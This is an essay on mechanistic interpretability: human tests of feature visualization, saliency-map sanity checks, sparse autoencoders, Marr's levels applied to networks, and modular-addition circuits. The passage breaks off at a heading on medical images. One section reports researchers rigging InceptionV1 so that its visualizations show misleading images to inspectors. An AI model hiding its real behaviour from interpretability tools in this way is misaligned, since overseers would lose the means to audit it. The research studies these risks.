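*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether better networks are easier to interpret. They might be if they make more human-like decisions or have enough units to give each feature its own. The study repeated the first task with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 online participants. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights, and their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million pictures.

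With photographs as examples, participants scored about 80% on every network. No network was easier to predict than InceptionV1, the oldest of the nine, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were slightly harder. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet varied much more, from about 60% to 85%.

The 80% score also depended on using the most extreme photographs. For two networks, the researchers instead chose test photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's responses, so about one photograph in a hundred activated the unit more strongly. Scores fell sharply, and with generated images they fell almost to chance. People had learned what the pictures that most activated a unit looked like, but not how it responded to less extreme examples.

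The researchers left out the first convolutional layers because people can interpret those filters directly. Their results therefore apply to later layers, where knowledge of Gabor filters helps least.

### A flaw in the test, and a replacement

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, used a control to find a flaw in the comparison between networks. They replaced the photographs that excited a unit most with photographs from the middle of its range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants should have dropped to chance, 50%, but they scored 60.0% on units from a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on units from a vision transformer. They could still rule out the test image that resembled the photographs that excited the unit least.

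In the 2023 comparison, the ResNet scored 83% and the transformer 80%. But the transformer beat its new baseline by about 27 points, while the ResNet beat its own by about 23. The flaw does not explain why photographs beat generated images in the first study, because photographs also did better when participants saw only images that excited the unit.

Colin and colleagues designed a test with no answer choices to eliminate. Participants studied examples of a feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active, and then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected it to be active. A click scores 50 on a spot of average activity and 100 on the most active spot. In a separate task, people described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

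The study used 377 participants and six vision transformers. It took its features from sparse autoencoders instead of from single units.

| Network | Training | Score for clicks | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, a smaller version | Labelled images | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 79.6 | 3.41 |
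| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 71.0 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, even though they were worst at locating its features. Their written descriptions of its features also agreed least with one another. Features were easier to interpret when their activity was concentrated in a small part of the picture, which may be why DINOv3, whose training encourages such concentration, did better than DINOv2.

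The four newer general-purpose networks all scored lower than ViT-B, which is about the same size. Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to a network's accuracy, but six networks are too few to establish this. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.60. They were not statistically significant, but only a much stronger correlation would have been, so a moderate trade-off is still possible.

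Some measurements do suggest that better networks are easier to interpret. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses computed interpretability scores, checked against user studies, and finds that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually score lower. Automated scores are attractive because testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. But they can fail where people's judgments are hardest to imitate. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), a measure of image similarity matched the human results for the early layers of a ResNet-50, but the paper describes it as only a good first proxy.

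Feature visualization has also improved since these tests began. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a method called MACO, whose images led to better predictions than the older method's in a test on 174 people. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a still newer method, which four people and two AI models rated clearer than MACO in a blind comparison. Those raters also described what the images had in common, but they were not asked to predict anything, and the DINOv2 result is a reason not to take an impression of clarity as a sign of understanding.

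### Explanations that language models write

Language models can explain their answers in words, so recent prediction tests often use those explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports how well a predictor could guess the answers of two small Qwen models with and without the models' explanations. With the explanations, accuracy rose from 65.7% to 69.5% for the smaller model and from 66.2% to 71.5% for the larger one. The explanations therefore contained some information about the models' behaviour, but they removed only 11% and 16% of the predictor's errors, respectively.

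The form of the explanation also matters. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* cites work by Hong and Roth in which a model's written reasoning was considerably more useful for predicting its answers than a list of the inputs that influenced it.

Many of these studies use a language model in place of the human predictor. This makes them cheap, but the language model can bypass the explanation, as the full title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* points out. It may solve the task itself and predict the same answer for the other model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) includes both human users and language models, so the two can be compared.

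### Saliency maps that hardly depend on the network

A saliency map explains one of a network's answers by colouring the pixels that most affect it, whereas feature visualization describes a unit. The simplest map shows the gradient of a category's score with respect to each pixel. These gradients look noisy in deep networks, so researchers developed variants that produce cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation, for example, discards negative gradients as it works back through the layers.

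In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one group of layers at a time, starting from the output. A network with random weights can't recognize a bird, so a map that explains how the trained network recognized one should change. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM gave nearly the same maps even after the whole network was random.

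In another test, networks trained on shuffled labels memorized more than 95% of those labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer.

Some methods gave mixed results, including one that multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. A black pixel has the value 0, so its product is always 0, and a white digit on a black background stays visible even if the gradients are random. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network, the signs of the values in this method's maps became unrelated to the original ones, but the outline of the bird was still there, so a person looking at the picture could easily miss the difference.

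The maps that changed least looked very much like the output of an ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained network. Adebayo and colleagues showed why with a network that slides one filter over an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The filter need not be an edge detector. For example, applying the filter [-2, 1, 0] to the pixels 10, 10, 10, 80, 80, 80 gives −10, −10, 60 and −80. Only the third output is positive, so the filter's weights become the gradients for the three pixels used to compute it, and every other gradient is zero. The resulting map is −2 and 1 on the two sides of the edge and zero everywhere else. In general, the network's units switch on or off in the same pattern throughout a uniform region, and an edge shows up in the map because it breaks that pattern.

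Later researchers questioned how much the check proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the check's result depends on the images. If each picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object. The study therefore put two objects in each picture and trained networks to name just one. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed from those for a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the outcome depends on how researchers randomize the weights.

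These replies show that guided backpropagation can depend on the network, but not that its maps are reliable on ordinary photographs, where nobody knows what the correct map is. Researchers still use the original check as a minimum requirement for new methods, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

### Networks altered to mislead feature visualization

Someone who controls a network can make its feature visualizations show almost anything. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, did this by adding a small circuit to InceptionV1. Part of the circuit distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that appear during feature visualization, with 99.5% accuracy. The circuit passes on the original unit's response when the input is a photograph and a different unit's response when it is an artificial image. As a result, a unit that responds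 to feathers in photographs can have a visualization that shows a doughnut.

When they treated the whole last layer this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce almost identical visualizations, with no change in accuracy. A dishonest developer could badly mislead an inspector who relied on these pictures.

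Most networks have not been tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They generated an image for each category and compared the activity it caused with the activity caused by photographs. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activity for a generated "cat" was no more similar to the activity for cat photographs than to that for other photographs. The similarity rose only in the last third. This is good evidence that the network processes generated images differently from photographs, even when it puts them in the same category. But the test covered only visualizations of whole categories, so it provides little evidence about units in early layers, such as the high-low frequency detectors.

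Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which inputs activate a unit most and least can't guarantee useful predictions about other inputs. Suppose one unit outputs x and another outputs x¹⁰, where x is a brightness between 0 and 1. Both respond least at 0 and most at 1, so their visualizations are identical, but at x = 0.9 the first outputs 0.9 and the second only about 0.35.

Feature visualization can still work in practice, even though the proof rules out a guarantee that it will. People in the first laboratory study predicted well above chance from generated images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form ideas and other methods to confirm them. Olah and the other OpenAI researchers had largely worked this way on InceptionV1, checking the generated images against photographs, tuning curves and the network's weights.

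Zimmermann and Brendel worked on this study and on the three from 2020, 2021 and 2023 in which people predicted how units respond, so the four are not independent. Colin and colleagues, who are from a different group, found a fault in the earlier method but also concluded that newer networks are not easier to interpret.

### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

Sparse autoencoders were supposed to solve the problem of units with several unrelated meanings. As with saliency maps, there is a question about whether their results depend on what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies of those models with random weights.

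A separate language model described each feature from examples of text that activated it. It then used the description to judge whether marked words in other passages activated the feature. The scores for random networks were often close to those for trained ones, especially among the larger networks.

A random network can produce features that are easy to describe because it still receives the same numbers each time a given word appears. A feature that responds only to the word "the" is simple to explain, but it shows nothing about what the network learned. When Heap and colleagues gave the network new random numbers each time a word appeared, the explanations' scores fell almost to chance.

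A different measure did separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but not in those of random networks. Earlier work on one-layer language models and on models trained on chess games had also found clear differences, so the problem lies more in the usual scores than in autoencoder features as a whole.

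In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the network. They compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some weights stayed at or close to their random starting values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the trained ones scored 0.90. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for detecting particular concepts, and 0.73 and 0.72 for changing one fact without disturbing others.

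One of these baselines is less random than it sounds, because its features only had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Such a feature can still have a similarity of about 0.6 (the square root of 1 − 0.8²) with whatever direction training favours. Even so, the scores can't show that an autoencoder has found the features a network really uses.

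Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders can recover known features, using artificial data made from 3,200 features with about 20 active at a time. When every feature was equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs found almost none of them, although they reconstructed about two thirds of the variation in the data. The fourth, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, TopK found 43% and the others found 7% to 9%. The features found were nearly all common ones, but rare features matter most for predicting unusual failures.

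TopK is therefore a real improvement, but it doesn't remove the difficulty with random networks, since Heap and colleagues mainly used TopK autoencoders too.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether autoencoders help with a more practical task that people already know how to do, detecting properties of text from a language model's activity. They compared autoencoders with simple probes trained directly on that activity, and chose difficult conditions, such as few examples or wrong labels, in which a dictionary of meaningful features might be expected to help. The autoencoders did better on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage.

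Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that a probe finds only properties that someone has already labeled, whereas an autoencoder can find features nobody was looking for, such as the missing curve detectors in InceptionV1. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a related case for treating even clearly described features as hypotheses, which researchers then test by changing the features and observing what the model does.

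### Why familiar features are persuasive

When a saliency map shows the outline of a bird, people readily take it as evidence that the network used the bird's shape, even if an edge detector would have drawn the same outline. Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias, because viewers already know which parts of the picture ought to matter.

Rediscovered features carry the same risk. Anyone who knows about Gabor filters or the visual cortex can readily explain a striped filter, and may not check whether the explanation is true of this network. Lehky and Sejnowski's units looked like edge detectors but helped to measure curvature. Le and Kayal's network had filters that responded to edges, yet it failed on most colour negatives, which kept every edge.

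*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends treating even the choice to study a unit, a feature or a circuit as a hypothesis. It cites mixed evidence on units. Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that a unit's selectivity was sometimes a poor guide to how much the network's performance depended on that unit, while Bau and colleagues found in 2020 that changing units with clear meanings altered a network's behaviour. The explanation behind the hand-written curve detectors passed a demanding test, since the researchers used it to build detectors that worked.

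In the human tests of vision networks, participants predicted the response of one unit or the location of one feature, not the network's answer. Even a perfect score would therefore not fully meet the demand that people be able to predict when a network will fail. Someone could learn exactly which photographs activate a detector for dogs' ears and still be unable to tell when the network will mistake a dog for a cat.

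## Marr's levels of analysis as a standard for explaining networks

Neuroscientists faced a similar gap between single units and whole systems in the 1970s. They had spent two decades recording from individual neurons and had found cells that respond to edges, to small moving dark spots and, in one study of monkeys, to hands. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that these discoveries described the visual system without explaining it.

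Marr imagined that someone had found a "grandmother cell", which fires only when a person's grandmother comes into view. The discovery would show that the cell exists, but not why the brain has it or how to build one from known cells. Scientists who knew those things should be able to program such a detector, and finding cells that detect hands had not helped anyone do that. By this test, the researchers who wrote InceptionV1's curve detectors by hand had explained them fairly well.

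Marr was just as critical of artificial intelligence. He objected that programmers had treated a working program as a theory of its task, when often the only way to find out whether it could handle a particular case was to run it. He was in effect demanding that people be able to predict the failures of programs they had written themselves.

### What a system computes, and why

Marr's main example was a cash register. It adds prices, and one can explain without opening it why it adds instead of multiplying. Buying nothing should cost nothing. Neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in two piles should change the total. Returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition. Marr called this argument the computational theory of the cash register. The choice of decimal or binary numerals and the rule for carrying digits belong to the level of algorithm,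 and the gears or transistors belong to the level of implementation.

Marr considered the top level the most important because what a visual system has to compute depends more on the problem than on the hardware. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Understanding the structure of feathers requires some knowledge of aerodynamics. Similarly, wiring can explain how a cell in the retina comes to respond as it does, but explaining why its receptive field should be round requires a theory of filtering.

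Marr's levels grew out of research on the fly's visual system, in which Tomaso Poggio and Werner Reichardt had separated circuits, algorithms and behaviour. Poggio recalls in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012) that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976) listed four levels, including separate levels for mechanisms and hardware, but Marr later merged those two.

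Several algorithms can carry out the same computation. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, gave the example of the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves. A digital computer calculates the transform in a series of steps, while an optical device computes it all at once with a laser and photographic plates. The mathematical theory of the transform is the same for both.

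### The edge theory of 1980, level by level

Marr and Hildreth (1980), in *Theory of Edge Detection*, applied this approach to edge detectors, a kind of feature that networks later relearned. Engineers already had many edge filters, but Marr complained that nobody had stated precisely what such a filter should do, so nobody could tell which was best.

At the computational level, Marr and Hildreth started from what causes changes of brightness in a scene, namely changes in lighting, in the distance or angle of a surface, and in how much light the surface reflects. These changes happen at definite places and at many sizes, so a filter should respond to a limited range of sizes and draw only on nearby points. The two requirements conflict because narrowing the range of sizes widens the area the filter must cover. The Gaussian, or bell curve, is the best compromise, and the axioms of scale-space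 theory also lead to it.

**Algorithm.** Brightness changes fastest where its second derivative passes through zero. A simple version of the second derivative is the filter [1, −2, 1]. On the pixels 10, 10, 10, 80, 80, 80 it gives 0, 70, −70, 0, and the sign changes exactly where dark meets bright. Marr and Hildreth combined the second derivative with the bell-curve blur in a single filter, the Laplacian of a Gaussian:

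∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴) · (1 − r²/2σ²) · exp(−r²/2σ²)

Here r is the distance from the filter's centre and σ is the width of the blur. The weights are negative in the middle and positive in a surrounding ring. Because the filter is round, a single filter finds edges in every direction. The program applies it with at least two values of σ and looks for zero-crossings that coincide. If a crossing has the same position and orientation at neighbouring values of σ, Marr and Hildreth assume that it has a single physical cause.

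**Implementation.** Cells that carry signals from the eye to the cortex have round receptive fields of nearly this shape. Some signal the positive values of the filtered image and others the negative values. Marr and Hildreth proposed that a simple cell in the cortex responds when neighbouring cells of both kinds are active, which means a zero-crossing lies between them. A row of such pairs would detect a short edge segment at one orientation.

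The theory has had mixed success. *Zero-crossing detectors in primary visual cortex?* reports receptive fields whose layout resembles what the theory requires. But some zero-crossings are not edges. For example, the pixel values 0, 10, 40, 50, 60, 90, 100 climb steeply twice, with a gentler slope between. Applying the filter [1, −2, 1] gives 20, −20, 0, 20, −20. The sign changes three times, and the middle change falls on the gentler slope. The image-processing guide *Zero Crossing Detector* therefore recommends treating the method as a general feature detector.

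In 1986 John Canny published the edge detector that most engineers came to use. Like Marr and Hildreth, he first stated what a good detector should achieve, but he derived a filter close to the first derivative of a Gaussian taken across the edge, a smooth version of [-1, 0, 1]. To find keypoints, SIFT subtracts one Gaussian blur from another, which gives nearly the same round filter that Marr and Hildreth used in 1980.

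Two groups reasoned from the purpose of edge detection and arrived at different filters. The purpose narrows the choice, but the result also depends on which requirements the theorist includes. Marr and Hildreth wanted to save computation by using one round filter, but that saving matters much less in a network with 64 or 96 filters in its first layer.

### The levels applied to trained networks

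The designers of a network choose its training goal, but training produces the solution. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) applies Marr's levels mainly to the designers' choices. For a convolutional network, the paper's top level is the goal of describing a scene in a way that doesn't change when objects move. The convolutional design is one possible algorithm for this, and the hardware that runs it belongs to the implementation level.

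Hamrick and Mohamed aim to make arguments about machine learning more precise. They discuss DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. A critic complained that DQN did not really know what a paddle or a ball was. Hamrick and Mohamed point out that this could be a complaint about the goal, since the designers rewarded points and not knowledge of objects, or about the implementation, since the network may represent objects poorly. Changing the reward would address the first complaint, but the second would require a different network.

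Davies and Khakzar reply that such an analysis covers the learning process but not what the trained network represents or does. They argue that without interpretation, Marr's levels apply to the trained network only trivially. One can call its lists of activity "representations" and its sequence of multiplications "the algorithm", but this is as uninformative as saying that a cash register's algorithm is whatever its gears do, even though it is correct. They divide the remaining work into finding what the activity represents and finding what operations the network performs on those representations.

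Researchers also need to investigate the top level, because the designers' stated goal doesn't determine what a network computes on new pictures. ImageNet's designers wanted networks to recognize a tench, but training rewarded any cue that predicted the label, including the fingers of anglers holding the fish.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) match the levels to methods from neuroscience. They put studies of behaviour at the top, including psychophysics, which measures responses to carefully varied stimuli. The pictures that combined a cat's outline with elephant skin were a test of this kind. The middle level covers methods for reading information out of the activity of many neurons, such as probes, and the bottom level covers methods that locate or disable particular parts. They think interpretability research has concentrated on the bottom level, implementation, and neglected the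 top one.

A language model that matches verbs to subjects illustrates the differences between Marr's levels. A researcher might claim that the model produces grammatical sentences, that it finds the subject and then works out whether it is singular or plural, or that certain units carry this information. Evidence that the units carry the information does not establish that the model follows those steps. Similarly, much of the evidence about phones in speech networks shows that units carry information about phones without establishing how the network uses it.

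### One goal and two algorithms

A small network trained on modular addition can be explained at all three levels. The task is to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime p. When p is 7, for example, 4 + 5 gives 2.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues published a study of a one-layer transformer trained on this task with p = 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorized those pairs and failed on the rest, and it started to get the others right only much later in training. Both stages satisfied the training goal, so the goal alone did not determine which function the network had learned.

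**Computation.** The network computes the remainder when a + b is divided by p. The cash register's conditions still hold, and adding p ones together now gives zero. Rotations around a circle divided into p equal steps follow the same rules, so there is good reason to represent these numbers as angles.

**Algorithm.** The network does represent them as angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, and the network stores its sine and cosine. It then combines the two inputs using standard identities such as

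cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

and gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). With p = 7 and k = 1, one step is about 51.4 degrees. The numbers 4 and 5 become 205.7 and 257.1 degrees, which add up to 462.9, or 102.9 after removing a full turn. That is two steps, so the answer is 2. Its score is 1, and the numbers next to it, 1 and 3, score 0.62.

With p = 113, one frequency is not enough to clearly separate the right answer from every wrong one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network added up the scores for five frequencies, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them. The network got worse when Nanda and colleagues removed these frequencies and improved when they removed the others.

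**Implementation.** The weights that encode each number store the sines and cosines. The rest of the network performs the multiplications, partly through attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different positions. Later layers turn the results into scores.

The same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a second algorithm in similar networks. They called the method above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. In one version of their transformer, attention always gave both inputs equal weight, so it could average them but not multiply them.

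The Pizza algorithm uses that average. It places both numbers on a circle and takes the point midway between them. When p is 7, the pairs (1, 1), (4, 5), (0, 2) and (3, 6) all sum to 2, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. The network has to identify that line to get the answer. Because the midpoints may fall on either side of the centre, it needs something like an absolute value, which it can build from units that compute max(0, x).

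| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Remainder of a + b | Remainder of a + b |
| Algorithm | Add two angles | Find the line that contains the midpoint |
| Implementation | Attention helps to multiply | Attention averages, later units take absolute values |

The algorithms have different weak points. The Clock treats all pairs with the same sum alike. In the Pizza, the signal depends on how far the midpoint is from the centre. On a circle of radius 1, that distance is 1 for (1, 1) but only 0.22 for (3, 6), so the network needs another frequency for such pairs. At frequency 2, the distance for (3, 6) is 0.90. Zhong and colleagues used this dependence to tell the algorithms apart. Marr had made the same point about human vision, that different algorithms for one computation tend to fail in different ways near the limits of their performance.

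No one could have predicted these weak points from the goal alone, or would have noticed them in the weights without finding the algorithm. This is the clearest case for using Marr's levels on trained networks, but it is also unusually easy, because the whole task fits in a table of 12,769 entries and mathematicians already knew its structure.

### How to decide which algorithm a network runs

Philosophers and computer scientists have since asked what makes it true that a network runs one algorithm rather than another. In 2025 Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard proposed a causal criterion, under which a network implements an algorithm if changing part of the network's activity has the same effect as changing the corresponding quantity in the algorithm. If some pattern of activity represents the angle of a, for example, then changing it to represent the angle of another number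 should change the network's answer as it would change the algorithm's.

Denis Sutter and colleagues showed the same year that this test is too easy to pass if researchers may use any rule, however complicated, to match activity to quantities. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, such rules can match any network to any algorithm. They also perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a grammatical task that those models could not perform. An account of this kind therefore needs a limit on the matching rule, much as a probe has to be simple for its success to be good evidence about the network.

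Maxime Méloux and colleagues found a related problem in very small networks trained on logical functions, where they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could each reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could fit more than one algorithm. An explanation that passes such a test may therefore not be the only one that does.

Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the Clock, the Pizza and other solutions to modular addition are versions of a single, more abstract procedure rather than separate algorithms. In this procedure, groups of units each narrow down the answer, and the network combines their results. Both descriptions can be right because they differ in level of detail. The more detailed one, which separates the Clock from the Pizza, is more useful for predicting which pairs of numbers the network will handle poorly.

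### A chip that engineers already understand

In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a system whose workings were already known, a simulation of the 6502 processor. The 6502 dates from the 1970s, has 3,510 transistors, and was used in early Apple and Atari computers. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

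Jonas and Kording had perfect data, including every connection and the state of every transistor at every moment. They disabled transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped one game from running but not the others. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding digits, that are not specific to any game, but by the usual logic of such studies they would count as "Donkey Kong transistors". The activity of a few transistors also depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though they do not represent brightness in any useful sense. The analysis revealed some real structure, but it did not produce anything like an engineer's account of the chip.

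These methods closely resemble removing units and plotting tuning curves in neural networks. More complete recordings won't solve the problem, because Jonas and Kording could already record the whole processor. Marr had predicted this difficulty, writing that someone who records from single elements of an ordinary computer is unlikely to discover what any of them does.

Defenders of interpretability have two good replies. First, the chip was a hard case. It runs any program, so its parts have no fixed connection to a game, whereas a classifier's units developed during training on one task. Removing InceptionV1's detector for right-facing heads, for example, caused the errors we would expect if the unit had been interpreted correctly. Second, the chip study lacked the top level. The chip runs Donkey Kong, but its computation is to carry out instructions. Nanda and colleagues knew what their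 network had to compute, so they could recognize the trigonometry in it.

The second reply helps less with image classifiers, because no theory of what recognizing a leopard requires is as exact as the theory of addition. Researchers can still test their methods on networks whose algorithms are already known. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a tool that turns a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer. If a method fails to recover the program from those weights, it is unlikely to do better on a network whose weights come from training.

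### Explaining the training instead of the result

In 2019, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording questioned whether a trained network has a short explanation. A programmer can define a network and train it to recognize objects with fewer than 100 lines of code, but training produces millions of weights, which hold knowledge about what thousands of things look like. They argued that researchers may be able to describe the architecture, the learning rule and the training data compactly, but not the finished network. They suspected the same is true of brains.

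Poggio had already moved in this direction in 2012, when he added learning and evolution as levels above computation. He noted that engineers who know how a machine can learn to recognize objects can reproduce the ability without understanding the algorithm the machine learns. He did not expect neural networks to achieve this. In May 2012, a few months before the ImageNet result, he wrote that deep learning was "likely to be just a distraction".

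Two of Poggio's colleagues objected to his new levels in remarks that he printed with the paper. Keith Nishihara thought that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, so it belongs beside vision, not above it. Joel Leibo did not see how a description of learning could completely describe the system that results. His objection also applies to Lillicrap and Kording's argument. The code is only 100 lines long partly because it refers to a million photographs, which hold most of the information.

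The theory of the first layer supports Lillicrap and Kording's view. Chowers and Weiss predicted the balance of frequencies in trained filters from the learning rule and the statistics of the images, without interpreting any individual filter. The modular addition network is evidence against it. The network has more than 200,000 weights, but a formula with five frequencies describes most of what it does. Anyone could read the training code, but it did not mention the sines and cosines in this formula.

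Which view is right probably depends on the task. Addition has a simple structure that a network can discover. Centuries of breeding produced the differences between the roughly 120 dog breeds in ImageNet, and the shortest description of those differences may be a long list of details. An explanation of a classifier might then be a readable procedure plus a large store of facts, much as a dictionary has a simple ordering but no formula for its contents. An engineer who knew how a detector was trained would still not know which photographs of sofas it would miss.

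### Objections to the levels themselves

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, review two philosophical criticisms of Marr's framework. Some philosophers think the computational level only names what needs explaining, and that only the other levels explain it. Others think a full account of the implementation would be enough.

Bechtel and Shagrir answer the first criticism by pointing to the "why". The visual system could apply many mathematical functions to an image, but sharp changes in reflected light often occur along the boundaries of objects, which is a reason to compute derivatives rather than, for instance, factorize numbers. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, complain that philosophers have largely ignored the "why" part of Marr's computational level. Shagrir (2010), in *Marr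 on computational-level theories*, adds that a computed function suits its task when relations inside the system mirror relations in the world. The modular addition network fits this account well, since turns around a circle combine the same way as the numbers they stand for.

They answer the second criticism by saying that engineers and scientists look for patterns of organization that work in many different materials. Without such patterns, the only way to explain a mechanism would be to simulate all of it. A complete list of a network's weights describes its implementation in this sense, and researchers have always had such lists.

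A third objection is that the levels are less separate than Marr's readers often assume. Marr himself called them loosely coupled and accepted that hardware affects the choice of algorithm. Poggio now wants researchers to study the connections between levels more. In two trained networks, a decision about implementation changed what the network learned to represent. Fixing the attention weights pushed Zhong and colleagues' transformer towards the Pizza algorithm, and splitting the 2012 ImageNet network between two graphics processors separated its colour filters from the rest.

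Bechtel and Shagrir also concede that Marr was too optimistic about the top level, because he thought the relevant facts about the environment would always be apparent. For a network, the environment is its training set, where the relevant facts can be unexpected, like the angler's fingers.

### Where an edge filter fits

Finding an edge filter in a trained network helps explain how the network works, at Marr's levels of algorithm and implementation. It doesn't explain why the network has the filter, which for a trained network is two questions.

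Asking why a filter exists can mean asking what it is good for, which is what Marr meant by "why", or what caused it to appear. The answers are the same for a hand-designed filter such as Canny's, which he chose for its ability to find edges. They can differ for a trained filter, as the experiments with random labels showed. Efficient coding, the idea that edge filters describe natural images with little redundancy, may explain what these filters are good for. The theory of gradient descent mainly addresses what causes them to appear.

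One cannot tell what the filter is for by examining it alone. Marr and Hildreth would have asked what its output helps to establish about the scene. In Lehky and Sejnowski's network, this was the curvature of a surface rather than the position of an edge.

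## What interpretability has delivered on systems in use

By Marr's standard, an explanation is complete only when it covers all three levels. An engineer who has to release a recognizer or a language model can use much less, such as an idea for a better design, a warning that a test result is misleading, or a lead on the cause of a fault. Researchers have reported examples of each. The warnings are the most substantial, and the large laboratories now mainly want such warnings from interpretability.

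### Design changes that began with a look inside

Interpretability research did not produce any of the main ingredients of current AI systems, such as the transformer, pretraining on huge amounts of text, and training with human feedback. The essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* objects that this overlooks many smaller contributions, from Zeiler and Fergus's revised filters to more recent examples such as register tokens and some alternatives to the transformer.

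Register tokens are the clearest case. In 2023 Timothée Darcet and colleagues found that about 2% of the image patches in DINOv2 had internal activity roughly ten times as strong as the rest. These patches were mostly in plain background, where neighboring patches look alike. Compared with the activity of normal patches, probes could recover less from this activity about the patch itself but more about the whole image. The researchers concluded that the network was using redundant patches as storage, so they added a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image and are discarded at the end. The unusually strong activity then disappeared from the patches. Accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%, but a method that finds objects from the network's activity improved from 35% to 55% on one standard test. DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, also has registers.

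A similar observation affected the design of language models. In the attention step, a model divides a total weight of 1 among the pieces of text it has read, in proportion to e raised to each piece's score. If it has read only two pieces, both irrelevant and with scores of −5, each still gets half the weight. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues showed that trained models avoid this by giving the surplus weight to the first piece of text, whatever it is. If the designer adds a third term with a score of 0 and no content, each irrelevant piece gets only 0.7%. OpenAI built a learned term of this kind into gpt-oss, the open model it released in 2025.

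The third example is less direct. Induction heads are components that let a language model continue "ABABA" with "B". In 2022, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used this behaviour as a test for state space models, which process text using a fixed-size memory. Existing models did badly on it, so the researchers designed one, H3, that could compare and recall earlier parts of the text. The better-known Mamba design borrowed from H3, and several companies now combine Mamba layers with attention. But researchers had used recall tests for years before anyone described induction heads, so H3 might well have appeared without that discovery.

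These design insights are real but modest. The researchers got them from simple measurements, such as the strength of a patch's activity or the share of attention a word received, without working out the network's whole algorithm.

### Shortcuts in medical images

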